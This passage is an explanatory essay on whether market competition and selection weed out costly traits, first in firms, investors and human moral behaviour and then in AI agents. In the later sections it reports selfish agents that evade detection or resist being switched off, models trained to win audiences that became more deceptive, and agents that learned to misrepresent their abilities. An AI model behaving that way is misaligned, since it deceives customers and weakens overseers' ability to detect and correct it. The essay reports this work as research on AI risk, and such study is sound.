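Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a firm can survive without trying to maximise profit or knowing why it makes money. He imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might mistake them for good planners.

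On this account, a firm needs to make some profit, which means doing better than its actual rivals, even if it falls short of perfect. If no runner in a race tries hard, the fastest one still wins. A wasteful habit that all firms share can therefore last until a firm without it appears.

In 1953, Milton Friedman went further and argued that economists may assume firms maximise their expected returns, because a business that does otherwise will lose resources and can continue only with outside money. Much of the later evidence concerns firms that receive such money or face too little competition to need it.

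Alchian also warned that long survival may be due to luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players' scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years. Similarly, we cannot judge how likely it is that a century-old firm survived by luck unless we know how many firms started.

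### Employers who pay to discriminate

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker applied the argument to prejudice. Suppose men earn 100 a week and equally skilled women earn 90, because many employers prefer men. An employer who hires 100 men pays 10,000 a week, while a rival who hires 100 women pays 9,000 for the same work. The first employer in effect spends 1,000 a week on a taste for discrimination. If competition is strong enough, the rival can cut prices until the first employer makes a loss.

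The prediction concerns pay more than prejudice. As unprejudiced firms expand, they hire more women and bid up women's wages. Once men and women earn the same, an employer who hires only men no longer loses money by it, so competition stops acting against the prejudice. Competition also does not remove prejudice among customers, since a firm that indulges its customers' tastes may earn more by doing so.

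*Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999) reported two tests. In the first, Black and Elizabeth Brainerd used the growth of US imports between 1977 and 1994. Imports should have made little difference to discrimination in industries that were already competitive, so they compared these with concentrated industries, where four firms had made at least 40% of sales. They measured the gap between men's and women's wages after adjusting for education, age and race. A rise of 10 percentage points in the import share narrowed this gap by about 6.6% in the concentrated industries, relative to the competitive ones. Overall, trade still lowered women's relative wages, perhaps because it hurt low-skilled workers, and the fall in discrimination offset only some of that loss.

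The other test used banking. Until the 1970s, most American states restricted where banks could open branches, which protected local banks from competitors. States lifted the restrictions at different times over the next 25 years, so researchers could compare bank employees with other workers, and states that had deregulated with states that had not. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, found that men's wages in banking fell by about 12% after deregulation and women's by only 3%. The share of women in managerial positions also rose by about 4 percentage points. Black and Strahan infer that protected banks had shared their extra profits with employees and given men the larger part.

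Other explanations are possible. Popov and Zaharia (2017) found that bank deregulation also narrowed gender gaps in the wider labour market, partly because it increased demand for workers and drew women into jobs. Bidner and Sand (2016) point out that a man's bargaining position in one industry depends on what he could earn in another. When deregulation lowers wages in trucking, where few women work, men who work in shops lose a good alternative but women don't, so the wage gap in shops may narrow without any change in prejudice. Black and Strahan's comparison across states makes it less likely that a nationwide trend of this kind explains their result. The findings in the Cato Institute's *Bank Competition and Entrepreneurial Gaps* fit Becker's theory better. After deregulation, the gender gap in entrepreneurship fell by 40% and the racial gap by 55%, with larger reductions in states where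 discrimination had been worse. But deregulation also made loans easier to get, and the gaps closed most in industries that rely on outside finance.

We can't tell from wages whether prejudiced employers closed or changed their behaviour. The sociologist Devah Pager looked at closures directly in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (2016). In an earlier experiment, she and her colleagues had sent matched black and white applicants to employers in New York. Six years later, 36% of the employers that had discriminated were out of business, compared with 17% of the others. A single hiring decision is a poor measure of an employer's prejudice, and badly run firms might both discriminate and fail, so the difference may not be due to the cost of discriminating. *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (2014), by Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner, followed new firms in Austria.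 Those that started with unusually few women for their industry tended to close sooner, and the survivors hired more women over time, so it seems that some prejudiced firms closed and others changed their behaviour.

### Which investors keep their wealth?

Among investors, the simplest trait that does not pay is spending. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and earn equal returns, but one spends 5% of her wealth each period and the other spends 4%. The ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's then falls by about 1% each period (0.95/0.96 ≈ 0.9896). It reaches one half after about 66 periods and 1% after about 440.

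The return cancels out of this calculation, but it determines whether the first investor becomes poorer in absolute terms. If both earn 10% a period, her wealth grows by 4.5% a period, and by the time she has half as much as the other investor, she has 18 times what she started with. If they earn less than about 5.3%, her wealth shrinks. Neither result depends on the number of investors in the market.

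Real investors also disagree about the future. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) examines which traders survive in complete markets, where they can bet on any possible event by buying an asset that pays out only if it happens. It proves that survival in these markets depends only on traders' patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, as long as the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits.

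Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two in a survival index. In their simplest example, patience is the share of wealth that a trader keeps each period, and

survival index = ln(share kept) − error in beliefs

The error is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the trader's own. If an event has a true probability *p* and a trader believes it to be *q*, the error is

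*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is how much the trader's wrong bets slow the growth of her wealth, on average, compared with correct bets. Traders whose index is below the highest in the market eventually lose all their wealth to the others. The table applies the index to three investors who bet on a fair coin.

| | Share kept | Believed chance of heads | Error | Survival index |
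|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor A | 95% | 50% | 0 | −0.0513 |
| Investor B | 96% | 55% | 0.0050 | −0.0458 |
| Investor C | 96% | 60% | 0.0204 | −0.0612 |

Investor A is right about the coin and would outlast C, but B outlasts both because B's higher saving rate outweighs a small error about the coin. Prices settle at B's belief and stay wrong. At these saving rates, the thriftier investor can misjudge the coin by about seven percentage points and still outlast A.

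The index includes how much a trader spends but not what she spends it on. An investor who spends 4% of her wealth on music does as well as one who spends 4% on wine. Competition of this kind would reduce the wealth spent on enjoyment without favouring one kind of enjoyment over another.

The theorem also assumes that traders can sell their future income in advance, which is how an impatient trader can end up with nothing. Nobody can legally sell a lifetime of future work, so a real person who spends a whole inheritance still has wages.

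Accurate beliefs may not help an investor if some bets are unavailable. In another example by Blume and Easley, two investors can invest only in one asset, which doubles their money each period. One knows this, while the other believes that the asset triples it. Given their preferences, the first saves a quarter of her wealth each period, and the second, expecting a higher return, saves three eighths. They start with equal shares, but by the thirteenth period the accurate investor has less than 1% of their joint wealth. She could have profited from her rival's mistake only by betting against it, and no asset allowed that bet. More generally, the economist Tarek Coury finds that incomplete markets preserve a range of beliefs, including false ones, no matter how patient the traders are.

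### Lucky gamblers in a large market

In papers published in 1990 and 1991, J. Bradford De Long and colleagues argued that noise traders, investors who act on mistaken beliefs, could prosper as a group. Overconfident investors underestimate risk and so take more of it, and risky investments pay more on average. De Long and colleagues accepted that a typical noise trader would fall behind other investors, but thought a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to raise the whole group's share of wealth.

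Blume and Easley reply that this confuses a very large number of traders with an infinite one. Suppose a careful investor earns a certain 5% every period, while a gambler bets everything each period, with an even chance of multiplying it by 2.2 or losing it all. The gambler's average gain is 10%, so while many gamblers are still playing, their combined wealth grows faster than that of an equal number of careful investors. But about half the remaining gamblers go bankrupt each period. If a thousand start, about one is left after 10 periods. A million would take about 20 periods to fall to one, and a billion about 30.

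Each thousandfold increase in the group's size therefore lets it last only ten more periods. The gamblers in Blume and Easley's model take milder risks, but Blume and Easley also conclude that, for any fixed number of traders, the noise traders' share eventually falls to nearly nothing. De Long and colleagues got the opposite result because their calculation assumed an infinite population, which never runs out of lucky gamblers.

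A steady supply of new noise traders would change the result. They would persist, as a harmful mutation does when copying errors keep recreating it. The 1990 paper assumed that the number of noise traders stayed constant and showed that they could then keep affecting prices.

### Why a profit-maximising firm may fail

Schaffer had shown that firms with market power may outlast profit-maximisers by harming them. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found that profit-maximisers can fail even when nobody harms them. In their model, a firm's earnings vary randomly, and it goes bankrupt if its capital runs out. Maximising profit means maximising the expected total of dividends paid to investors, with later dividends counting for less.

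Extra capital makes a firm safer, but each additional unit adds less to its earnings than the last. Beyond some level, a unit is worth more to investors as a dividend than as a reserve, so a profit-maximising firm pays out everything above that level. This caps its reserve, so a long enough run of losses will eventually wipe it out.

Suppose a firm gains one unit of capital with probability 0.6 each period and loses one with probability 0.4, and that the most profitable ceiling is 10 units. If it starts at the ceiling, it will go bankrupt after 800 periods on average. A second firm with the same earnings and starting capital pays out 0.1 units every period, half its average earnings, and keeps the rest. Its reserve tends to grow, and it has a nearly 90% chance of never going bankrupt.

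Dutta and Radner show that the second firm can attract money even though it pays investors less, provided that good projects can return more than investors demand. The entrepreneur can then forgo some of the return and still pay investors enough. If new firms are diverse enough, practically none of those that survive for a long time will have been maximising profit.

This result measures how many firms survive, not how much wealth their owners gain. The owners of the bankrupt firm received dividends, which they may have used to start other firms. The second firm's reserve helps it survive, so it is not a useless trait in the original argument's sense. Spending the same money on paintings for the boardroom would not have made the firm safer.

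Prices can keep markets from selecting efficient firms in another way. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains that early models held prices fixed, so one type of firm was always the most profitable. When prices respond, a firm's advantage depends on how much capital its rivals have. The mix of firms may then never settle, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones.

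### Inefficient firms that stay in business

Firms that make the same product differ widely in productivity, whereas they should be about equally productive if competition quickly removed whatever did not pay. Chad Syverson's review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, 2009) found ratios of more than five to one in those two countries. It estimated that if capital and labour were as well distributed among plants as in the United States, manufacturing productivity would rise by 30 to 50% in China and 40 to 60% in India.

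Bad management accounts for part of these gaps, though some are errors of measurement and others reflect differences in quality that the data do not record. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) had interviewers question managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and score 18 practices, such as how the firm tracked its output and whether it promoted people for good work. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and less likely to fail. Even so, every country had a long tail of very badly managed firms still in business.

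Bloom and Van Reenen found that bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed from father to eldest son. A family can accept a poor return on its own money for decades, perhaps because it values control of the firm for its own sake. This is the kind of support Friedman mentioned.

Distance also protects firms. Ready-mixed concrete hardens within hours, so a plant competes only with others nearby. In a 2004 study, Syverson found that areas with denser demand for concrete had higher average productivity and fewer very unproductive plants. Customers there could switch suppliers easily, so the worst plants could not survive. The number of suppliers a customer could reach mattered more than the size of the national industry.

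Firms can also keep a useless practice out of ignorance. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave free consulting to randomly chosen large Indian textile plants, and their productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Many owners had not heard of the practices the consultants introduced, or had doubted they would be profitable. Better-run rivals had not driven these firms out. Tariffs limited foreign competition, and well-run firms often grew only as large as the owner's male relatives could supervise, because owners did not trust outside managers.

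Selection also acts on profit, which can differ from efficiency. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) separated the two in industries with simple products such as plywood, concrete and sugar. A plant's survival depended heavily on demand for its product, so an inefficient plant with loyal customers could outlast an efficient one without them.

### Scruples that raise costs

Andrei Shleifer argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) that competition can lead to child labour and bribery even if nobody is unusually greedy. If one importer bribes customs officers to reduce the duty on its goods, it can undercut those that pay in full. Honest importers must then bribe too, lose customers, or accept lower profits. Shleifer adds that competition lowers owners' incomes, so they can afford to give up less money for their principles.

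He argued that competition may still make societies more ethical in the long run, because it also encourages innovation and growth, and people may be willing to pay more for ethical conduct as they become richer. Rich countries, for example, have much less child labour than poor ones. This effect depends on competition leaving people with a surplus. They would have none if their numbers grew as fast as their wealth, as in Bostrom's account of uploads.

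Sellers can keep a costly scruple under competition if customers will pay for it. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015), Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao set up laboratory markets in which firms could sell a cheap product that harmed a third person or a more expensive one that did not. Many buyers paid more for the harmless product, even over repeated rounds and when more sellers competed. People still showed less concern for the third person in the market than in a comparable choice outside it. Customers also reward only what they can see, so a seller that hides the harm may do better than one that avoids it. The same may be true of language models trained to win customers.

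### Mice, money and markets

In an experiment reported in *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Germany money to let a mouse die. The mice were healthy, left over from laboratory work, and would have been killed if not for the experiment. If a participant refused the money, the researchers paid for the mouse to live out its life.

Some participants chose between receiving €10 and saving the mouse. In a second condition, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In a third, seven buyers and nine sellers traded in one market. The share of people willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less was 46% among individuals, 72% among sellers who faced one buyer and 76% among sellers in the larger market. Most of the increase came from having a trading partner, and going from two traders to sixteen added only four percentage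 points.

Friedrich Breyer and Joachim Weimann (2015) warned against drawing conclusions about policy from this result. Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir pointed out in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023) that the traders had made their decision over several rounds, whereas the individuals had decided only once. They reproduced the original pattern, but found that people who repeatedly made the decision alone also became less moral. Repetition, rather than the market, may therefore have caused the decline.

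The result of a single experiment can depend heavily on such details. Christoph Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023). They chose 45 of the 95 designs at random and ran them all online, with 18,123 participants. On average, competition had a small harmful effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had faced competition would have behaved less morally than a randomly chosen person who had not about 52% of the time.

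The results varied between designs by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects differed by about 1.6 times the typical standard error of a single design. With about 400 people per design, that is a spread of roughly 0.16 standard deviations, nearly twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The average alone is a poor guide to what a particular kind of competition will do.

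### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

A trader who refuses a harmful deal may suspect somebody else will accept it. Economists call this the replacement excuse, and unlike most effects of competition on conduct, it depends directly on the number of traders. Suppose each of the other traders has a 5% chance of accepting the deal. A refusal then prevents the harm 95% of the time with one other trader, 60% with ten, and only 0.6% with a hundred. In a large enough market, the excuse is factually correct even if nearly everyone has scruples.

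In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber tested how people respond when their own decision is unlikely to change the outcome. Some participants decided alone whether one mouse would die in exchange for money. Others decided in groups of eight, and eight mice died if at least one member agreed. One member's refusal could therefore save the mice only if the other seven also refused, and the chance of that is just over 1% if 46% of people are willing to agree, as in the earlier experiment. A significantly larger share of people agreed in groups than alone, and those who thought their own decision unlikely to matter were more willing to agree.

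The excuse that someone else would do it anyway does not always work. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir gave participants selfish options that another person could take if they declined. The possible replacement made participants more selfish when there was no social norm against the act, but made no difference when people widely regarded the act as immoral. A rule like "do not take part in this", which applies whatever the consequences, may therefore hold in a market of any size, while a concern only for the outcome weakens as the market grows.

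Large markets can also do more harm without changing anyone's principles. If each trader can make only one deal, someone who refuses reduces the number of harmful deals. If traders can make as many as they like, the least scrupulous can make all the deals that others refuse. Andreas Ziegler, Giorgia Romagnoli and Theo Offerman compared these two kinds of market in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*. Moral restraint disappeared completely when traders could make several deals, but not when each could make only one. They attribute this mainly to the excuse that someone else would make the deal anyway, and less to the least moral traders making the deals that others refuse.

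Like the public goods games, these experiments did not include selection, so they show only how people adjust their behavior. A manager who pays bribes only because rivals do may stop when the police start enforcing the law. But if honest managers have gone out of business and dishonest ones have trained their successors, enforcement has to overcome habits as well as incentives.

People can also leave a trade without losing their principles or their livelihood. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) found that students in India who cheated in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs, where corruption was common. In Denmark, where corruption is rare, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found that the more honest students preferred public service. Honest Indians who avoid government work become engineers or shopkeepers instead, so honesty may become rarer in one occupation without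 becoming rarer in the population. This would no longer hold if every occupation rewarded dishonesty, because honest people could not avoid the pressure by changing jobs.

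## What happens when AI agents are put under selection?

A company that wants a less scrupulous manager has to find and train one. If it uses AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, it can replace one with another in minutes and run as many copies as it can pay for. In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour selfish agents even if nobody sets out to build them.

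Hendrycks starts by arguing that AI agents meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another; new versions resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs; and some versions spread more widely than others. He calls an agent selfish if it spreads its own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it has any intentions.

One of Hendrycks's examples compares an agent whose instructions forbid breaking the law with one whose instructions forbid only getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and it has more options when the law restricts the first, so it will generally do better. Competitors then copy it or lose business. An agent also lasts longer if a company depends on it too heavily to switch it off. He thinks careful developers alone could not keep such agents from spreading, because less careful developers would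 supply them. To counter this, he suggests designing agents' motivations carefully, limiting what agents can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

### Is AI development more like dog breeding?

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets those conditions, yet many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself, and people still decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw.

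Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. On this view, the traits that spread depend on what the selectors want, so whether helping people lowers an agent's fitness depends on who decides which agents to copy.

In a market, many separate decisions can add up to a result that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has not made other dangerous technologies less safe. Airlines compete hard for passengers, yet flying has become much safer, because accidents drive customers away and regulators set standards. The comparison is weaker for deception, because customers hear about plane crashes but don't know when an agent has successfully deceived them.

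Boudry and Friederich also consider agents that understand how people select them and hide their selfishness to survive. They reply that such an agent must already be selfish, so selection does not explain where its selfishness came from. For a Darwinian explanation, the selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply about scheming agents, but deception can spread without any scheming. If customers prefer sales agents that exaggerate, and never discover the exaggeration, it will become more common.

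How well domestication works then depends on how often people catch the deception. Suppose deceptive agents multiply 10% more per generation than honest ones. They will still decline if inspectors find and delete more than about 9% of them each generation. If the inspectors can examine only 1,000 randomly chosen agents per generation, they can delete that share only while there are fewer than about 11,000 agents. Population growth would then favour deception unless inspection grew too. But inspectors of software have one advantage over inspectors of people, because a fault they find in one agent is present in every exact copy of it.

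### Where the two sides agree

Boudry and Friederich share Hendrycks's fear of AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing time. Many generations of such competition could produce agents that seek power and resist being switched off. They argue that even then, highly intelligent systems might plan their own redesign instead of leaving it to blind selection.

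Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry took up the argument in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". According to its abstract in The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral. According to a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems could pass on improvements they had acquired or designed, without waiting for useful random mutations, and the three researchers want humans to keep complete and centralised control over how AI systems reproduce.

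The remaining disagreement is mostly about how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note that Boudry accepts the threat but thinks they overstate how near it is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible harm.

### What would competition select?

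Most agents in recent experiments are built on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Such an agent's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and its prompt, the written instructions it receives. Competition might change which companies survive, which models they use, which prompts they give those models, or which strategies the models write.

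Some of these changes are easier to reverse than others. If a company replaces a cautious prompt with a reckless one, the model's weights stay the same, so restoring the old prompt may restore the old behaviour. If training has altered the weights, or companies have deleted the cautious model, they may have no cautious version left to restore.

Selection among agents also differs from training, in which a developer adjusts one model's weights so that it scores better on some measure. Under selection, some agents disappear and others replace them, as on Alexander's island of rats. A model may also behave differently simply because its prompt describes a competition, without any training or selection.

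### A market of 20 agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Hendrycks's argument so far. The study used populations of 20 agents that all ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. In one market, the researchers fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they ignored mistakes but charged one unit for every token, or fragment of text, that an agent wrote. An agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and a new agent took its place. A language model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a control condition without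 payments, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and randomly chose which agents' prompts to reword.

The agents had no access to the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan for the market. The model that reworded the prompts had no access to the rules either. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
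|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In both markets, the average agent lost more than 200 units in the first round, a rate that would bankrupt it in about five rounds. Where the researchers charged for tokens, this pressure produced prompts such as "You are a silent calculator". Agents that skipped their working wrote less, so they lasted longer, but usually got the answer wrong. The collapse took only about 48 replacements per run, roughly two and a half times the population size. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

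Accuracy disappeared from this market because agents could rarely be accurate without writing out their working, which lowered their earnings. Accuracy itself did not lower them. People in this debate usually cite by-product traits as traits that survive because they are tied to something useful. Competition can also remove a harmless trait because it is tied to a disadvantage.

Without a control condition, readers could easily attribute too much of the change to selection. In the control, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection, perhaps because the model tended to make prompts more detailed when it reworded them. This rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was about half as large as the rise in the market that fined mistakes. Selection still made a difference, since accuracy in that market ended significantly higher than in the control. Token use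 also increased but did not end significantly higher than in the control, so rewording alone might explain that increase.

The result partly supports both sides of the debate. People set the payment rules and controlled all the copying, so this was domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense. It still produced agents that no customer would want, because the researchers' selection also brought out a trait they had not selected for. But the agents did not seek power or resist replacement, and a customer who checked their answers would soon have stopped using them. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore expect the problem to be worse where people cannot or do not check the work.

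### Cooperation over ten generations

An earlier experiment, reported in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), applied selection to generosity. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played a version of the donation game for 12 rounds. In every round, half of the agents chose how much to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. If every donor gave away everything, average holdings would rise to 15 units in the first round and double in each of the next 11, reaching 30,720.

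No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect repayment from the same partner. The donor could see what its partner had given in the previous round, what that partner's own partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. At the end of each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own before the next generation began. The agents knew they were supposed to maximise their holdings and that the best half would survive.

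The outcome depended on which of three 2024 models the agents used. Average holdings rose over ten generations in three of five populations built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell in all five built on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase in those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Population size and the selection rule were the same each time, so neither can explain why altruism grew in some populations and declined in others.

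The starting level of generosity may have mattered too. In the three successful Claude populations, the original agents gave away 50% to 54% of their holdings on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation has to start above some threshold, as it does for tit-for-tat, but five populations are too few to locate it.

When agents could also spend some of their own holdings to reduce a partner's, the Claude populations became richer, although they used this punishment in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in about 14% of encounters and became much poorer. As in the experiments on people, punishment helped or harmed depending on how the players used it.

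These results do not show that selection itself made agents more generous. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Donations could therefore have risen or fallen even if survivors had been chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this problem. Pilgrim and colleagues added their control condition to address it, but they used an arithmetic market instead of a donation game.

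In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate?* (2025), Richard Willis and colleagues asked language models to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some aggressive, some cooperative and some neutral. They then simulated selection among the strategies, which spread through a population according to their scores. Whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better depended partly on which model had written them. The models did not change, so a company could replace a strategy that had spread this way without retraining a model.

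### Competition without selection

Training a model to win can make it less honest even if no agent replaces another. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences of customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In the election, votes rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. This happened even though the models were told to stay truthful.

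The researchers trained the models by changing their weights, rather than selecting among agents. But the result suggests what selection would favour if such audiences decided which models to copy. The audiences would be unable to see one of the traits they were selecting for. They were simulated, however, and real customers might notice more or have other ways to check.

Like Alexander's garment manufacturer, agents can also adapt by changing their own behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on the results and rewrote their own prompts. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

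*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) changed only the situation described in its prompts. Language-model agents debated one another in a contest where one could gain only at another's expense. Under this pressure, they became more aggressive and did worse at the task, but feedback from a judge focused on the task reduced the problem. The experiment shows how models respond when told they are competing, but not whether aggressive agents would outlast calm ones. The agents' poorer results suggest that aggressive ones might not.

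*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studied populations of 16 agents with mixed moral motives. The agents chose partners, played the prisoner's dilemma and learned from rewards over 30,000 episodes. A selfish agent's reward was its own score in the game, while a utilitarian agent's reward was the pair's combined score. A "kind" agent received 5 points for cooperating, whatever its partner did, which was more than the 4 points the game gave for defecting against a cooperator. Other types were rewarded for equality, inequality, aggression or exploiting a cooperator.

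Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types. Some moral types led selfish agents to cooperate more. Agents could avoid choosing partners with bad records, and an earlier study had found that such choice can produce cooperation even when every agent is selfish.

In the study by Tennant and colleagues, however, no agent died or was copied, and the researchers fixed each agent's motives in advance. A kind agent that earned nothing from a defector still received its own reward for being kind, so it stayed kind. If copies of high scorers had replaced low scorers, kindness might have disappeared, or it might have survived because kind agents attracted better partners. The experiment shows how moral and selfish agents influence each other, but not which of them would survive.

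### Does a larger population remove costly traits?

None of these experiments shows a disadvantageous trait disappearing because the population grew. Pilgrim and colleagues used 20 agents throughout, Vallinder and Hughes used 12, and Tennant and colleagues used 16. In populations this small, drift can hide even large disadvantages. Among 20 agents, selection cannot reliably remove a trait that lowers fitness by less than about 5%. Charging for tokens still had a visible effect because long answers quickly bankrupted agents.

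Larger populations of language-model agents would have been expensive. At 2024 prices, a run with 12 Claude agents over ten generations cost $10.21, so a run with 12,000 agents would have cost about $10,000 if costs had grown in proportion to the number of agents.

Simulations can include far more agents when the agents are much simpler. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) varied the starting population from 128 to 32,768 agents. Each agent had its own small neural network and lived on a grid, where it had to gather water, energy and the material it needed to reproduce. Offspring inherited their parent's network with small random changes. The researchers set no goal and gave no rewards, but agents that gathered more left more offspring.

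In one of the worlds, a beach, agents that wandered inland often could not find their way back to the water and died on land, where the material in their bodies stayed. In a typical run in which agents had no compass, this gradually emptied the water of material, and the population died out after about 185,000 time steps. Agents with a compass could evolve to travel inland, collect the material the dead had left and return to the water.

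Compass agents evolved these trips in every run that started with at least 2,048 agents. In smaller worlds, the behaviour appeared less reliably and populations died out more often. Yohan J. John describes a world of 10,000 agents in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (2026), a report for Harvard's Kempner Institute. John explains that chance events or harmful mutations could wipe out useful behaviours in small worlds. Larger populations had more time to recover.

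This fits the theory of drift, which predicts that larger populations keep useful traits more reliably. But Bejjani and colleagues enlarged the world along with the population, so every run started equally crowded, with one agent per 32 grid squares. The larger populations therefore also had more space and longer distances to travel, so the number of agents may not be the only cause of the difference between worlds.

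Population size can also be a result of evolution instead of a cause. In Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), thousands of agents evolved without resets, and their numbers rose and fell with the available resources and their ability to collect them. If agents evolve to find food better, more of them can survive. So when population and skill rise together, the larger population may not have produced the skill.

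Researchers could use the simulation by Bejjani and colleagues to test the argument from competition directly. Its agents already inherit a colour, which has no effect on survival unless other agents can see it. Researchers could make one colour use slightly more energy, enough to lower fitness by 0.1%, and start with a population in which every agent had that colour. By Kimura's formula, a mutant of another colour would be 1.1 times as likely as a neutral mutant to take over a population of 128, but about 65 times as likely in a population of 32,768. These figures assume that the effective population is as large as the actual number of agents, which is unlikely when offspring are born next to their parents.

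Such a test would also have to run for thousands of generations, whereas Vallinder and Hughes ran their populations for only ten. Researchers would have to give every population the same amount of food and space per agent, and include a control in which the colour used no extra energy. Otherwise they could mistake the effects of crowding or biased mutation for the effect of population size.

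## Could agents with other aims hold their own indefinitely?

The agents in the simulated arithmetic market could not adapt to it on purpose because they had no way to find out how it paid. More capable agents could adapt deliberately. For example, an agent that loves music might foresee a long contest, give up music while it lasts, do whatever its most ruthless rivals do, and return to music once nobody can threaten it. Its love of music would not affect its behaviour during the contest, so competition would not select against it.

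The AI researcher Paul Christiano used the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for a general version of this idea, in which agents with any final aim can copy the ways others gain power and so suffer no competitive disadvantage. In a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrated it with a utilitarian who wants to maximize happiness and a rival that wants to maximize paperclips. Both need matter, energy and security first, so they can behave identically until the end, when one creates happy minds and the other makes paperclips. If the utilitarian starts with a tenth of all resources, it should still have about a tenth at the end.

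The assumption is about which aims the work serves, whoever does it. Carlsmith gives the example of a parent who hires a security guard to protect the children. The guard does the work, but it serves the parent's values. He expects AI systems to outperform people at almost every kind of labour, yet human values could stay competitive if those systems served those values.

### A race across the universe

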